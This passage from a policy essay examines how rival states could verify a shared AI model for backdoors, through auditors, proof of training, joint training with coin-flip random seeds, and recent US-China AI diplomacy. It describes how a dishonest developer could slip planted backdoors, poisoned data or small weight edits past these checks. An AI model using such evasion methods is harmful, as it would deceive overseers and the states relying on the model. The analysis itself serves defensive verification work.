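A developer that won't show its training data to a rival might show it to third-party auditors. They would examine the weights, data, code and earlier versions of the model at a secure site. They would publish their findings with a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string calculated from the file. Altering even one bit of the file would change the fingerprint, so the recipient could calculate the fingerprint of its own copy to confirm that the auditors had examined the same model.

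This would give the auditors what helped the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game, without giving it to the rival. But neutrality is a weak guarantee, as Crypto AG's customers discovered. Few organisations outside the United States and China have the experts and computers to examine a frontier model, and those that do may depend on one of the two countries for staff or equipment. Relying on one auditor also gives anyone attempting bribery or spying a single target.

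The two states could instead appoint several auditors that distrust one another, for example one chosen by each side and one by a third country. Suppose each would find 60% of backdoors, and they miss different ones at random. The chance that all three miss a given backdoor is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

If the giver has corrupted one of them, the other two still miss only

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

As with several scanners, this works only if the auditors use different methods and hide some of their tests from the giver. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure test environments that keep the test questions private.

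The states also have to decide what happens when the auditors disagree. If one objection is enough to reject a model, a government that wants a pretext can have its auditor block every exchange. If the majority decides, two careless auditors can outvote the one that found a problem. A better rule is to count an accusation only if the accuser gives the others evidence they can reproduce, such as a trigger that makes the model misbehave. The drawback is that this rule would also dismiss an honest auditor who has only statistical grounds for suspicion.

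Others can't reproduce an auditor's failure to find a backdoor in the way they could reproduce a discovery. Bucknall and colleagues list "verifiable audits", whose reported results others can confirm, as a subject for joint research. Such audits could reveal that an auditor lied about a test, but not that the test was too weak. Each extra auditor also increases the risk that secrets belonging to the party sharing the model will leak.

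### Repeating part of the training

With more disclosure, the recipient could check the training itself. Bucknall and colleagues cite *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, as work on whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset. Proposals of this kind are often called proof of training. In a simple version:

1. The giver saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training and records the data it used in between.
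2. It sends the recipient fingerprints of all the checkpoints and data, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The recipient chooses some intervals at random.
4. The giver hands over the checkpoints, data and code for those intervals.
5. The recipient repeats the training for each one and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose training is divided into 1,000 intervals and the recipient repeats 50 of them. If the original training cost $300 million, the check would cost about $15 million. It would have about a 96% chance of catching a giver that had tampered with 60 intervals, but only a 5% chance if the giver had tampered with just one.

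That is a serious weakness, because an attacker can edit a model's weights in one step. The recipient can partly compensate by checking for sudden jumps between checkpoints and always rerunning the last training intervals. A backdoor the giver planted earlier would have to survive the rest of training, although the Sleeper Agents experiment suggests that some could.

Another obstacle is rounding, which can make repeated training give slightly different weights. When a chip rounds, the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which it rounds up to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but they split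 huge sums among thousands of processors, and the order of addition can vary between runs. Each small difference then affects the next step of training.

The recipient therefore has to accept a repeated interval that ends close to the giver's checkpoint, even if the two don't match exactly. A dishonest giver could try to keep its changes within that margin. Because each check starts from the giver's own checkpoint, many small changes in the same direction could add up without any check failing. Engineers can narrow the margin by using identical chips and software and forcing the additions into a fixed order, which slows training.

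Cryptography could in principle let the recipient verify the training without repeating it. The giver would attach a mathematical proof that it had carried out each step correctly, which the recipient could check quickly. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, which is discouraging for a frontier model.

Even a perfect proof would not reveal poisoned documents in the data. If 0.00016% of the documents were poisoned, roughly the share in the 250-document experiment, a recipient who read 100,000 at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one. An AI model could scan every document, but it would have to identify an ordinary-looking note about a software fix as an attack.

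Developers also use other models to write training examples and score answers, and those models could have backdoors too. A scoring model with a backdoor could reward bad behaviour whenever a trigger appeared, and the training records would still look correct. The recipient would also have to investigate how the giver had made each of these models.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that checking the computation is enough only when the customer has decided how to train the model and just needs someone else's computers. Verification is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise. A state that wants its rival's model usually needs that expertise, because it could not have designed the training itself. To let it judge the data and methods, the rival would have to disclose most of what makes its model better.

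### Training the model together

The two states could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the data and code at the start and training the model together. Each could examine the documents the other contributed and repeat the steps the other carried out. But one state could still tamper with the random numbers used in training, which is all a trainer has to do to plant a backdoor in the networks described by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues.

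Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the party checking the model could supply the random numbers, or that the trainer could prove it had drawn them properly. But if both states intend to use the model, whichever supplies the numbers could hide a pattern in them and exploit it against the other. A third suggestion, having several computers produce the numbers together, suits rivals better. The result is safe as long as at least one computer follows the procedure.

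The basic method is a coin flip between two parties who cannot see each other's coin. If one side simply flipped a coin and announced the result, it could lie. Suppose instead that Washington and Beijing do the following:

1. Washington secretly picks 0 or 1 and a long random password. It calculates a fingerprint of the two together and sends Beijing the fingerprint.
2. Beijing announces its own 0 or 1.
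3. Washington reveals its number and password, and Beijing checks that they give the same fingerprint.
4. The result is 0 if the two numbers match and 1 if they differ.

Beijing cannot work out Washington's number from the fingerprint without guessing the password. Once Beijing has announced its own number, Washington cannot switch, because it has no practical way to find another number and password with the same fingerprint. If either side picks at random, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other picked, so each side only has to trust its own random choice.

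They can do this with many digits at once. If Washington's digits are 1011 and Beijing's are 0110, the result is 1101. With 256 digits, they have a seed that a public program can use to generate all the random numbers for training, including those that set the starting weights and the order of the documents. Both sides can run the program and confirm that training began from those weights.

Both of those backdoors require someone to choose the numbers to fit a secret pattern, and neither side can do that with a shared seed. In Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, some pattern would almost certainly fit by chance, but finding it would take far too much computing.

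The two sides must settle the data and code before they flip the coins, or one of them could adjust the code to suit the seed. Washington also learns the result slightly before Beijing does and could refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome. The agreement should treat a refusal as a breach, not as a reason to flip again.

The coin flip does not protect against poisoned data that both sides accepted, or against backdoors in the shared equipment. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an international research cluster could be used to test verification methods. That seems a sensible place to start, since a failure there would do much less harm than a failure in a jointly trained frontier model.

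Joint training is the most politically difficult arrangement. The leading state gives up its advantage and teaches its rival how to build such models, and both have to agree on thousands of technical choices. Rivals have worked together successfully on the International Space Station, but ITER, a fusion project that also includes rivals, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A model that took even two years longer to build than its competitors would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

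### What Washington and Beijing were discussing in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments were discussing much more modest steps. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the September talks would be their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Asia Times expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection to lead the agenda when Xi Jinping visited Washington that month.

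After the visit, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Chan describes the American proposal as a notification system for incidents that affect national security.

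An incident channel could somewhat help a state that relied on its rival's model. If the model behaved strangely, the state could privately ask the rival for an explanation before accusing anyone, but it would have only the rival's word that the explanation was true. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, which is one of the subjects on which Bucknall and colleagues recommend cooperation.

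Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as warm, though a dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

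The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that thinks this way is unlikely to give its best model to China. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

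Public accounts of these meetings do not mention any exchange of models, and both governments were moving to tighten export controls. The United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A month earlier, on 16 October, China had published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies.

China's draft export rules would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for national defence or critical information infrastructure. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that China could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more weights, or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size, although the draft does not name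 them. Companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Beijing could therefore presumably approve the gift of a restricted model to another state.

The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft exempts access through programming interfaces. If China adopts it in this form, foreigners will find it easier to use China's most advanced models on Chinese servers than to obtain the weights. They could then test the models only as black boxes, and their data would go to China.
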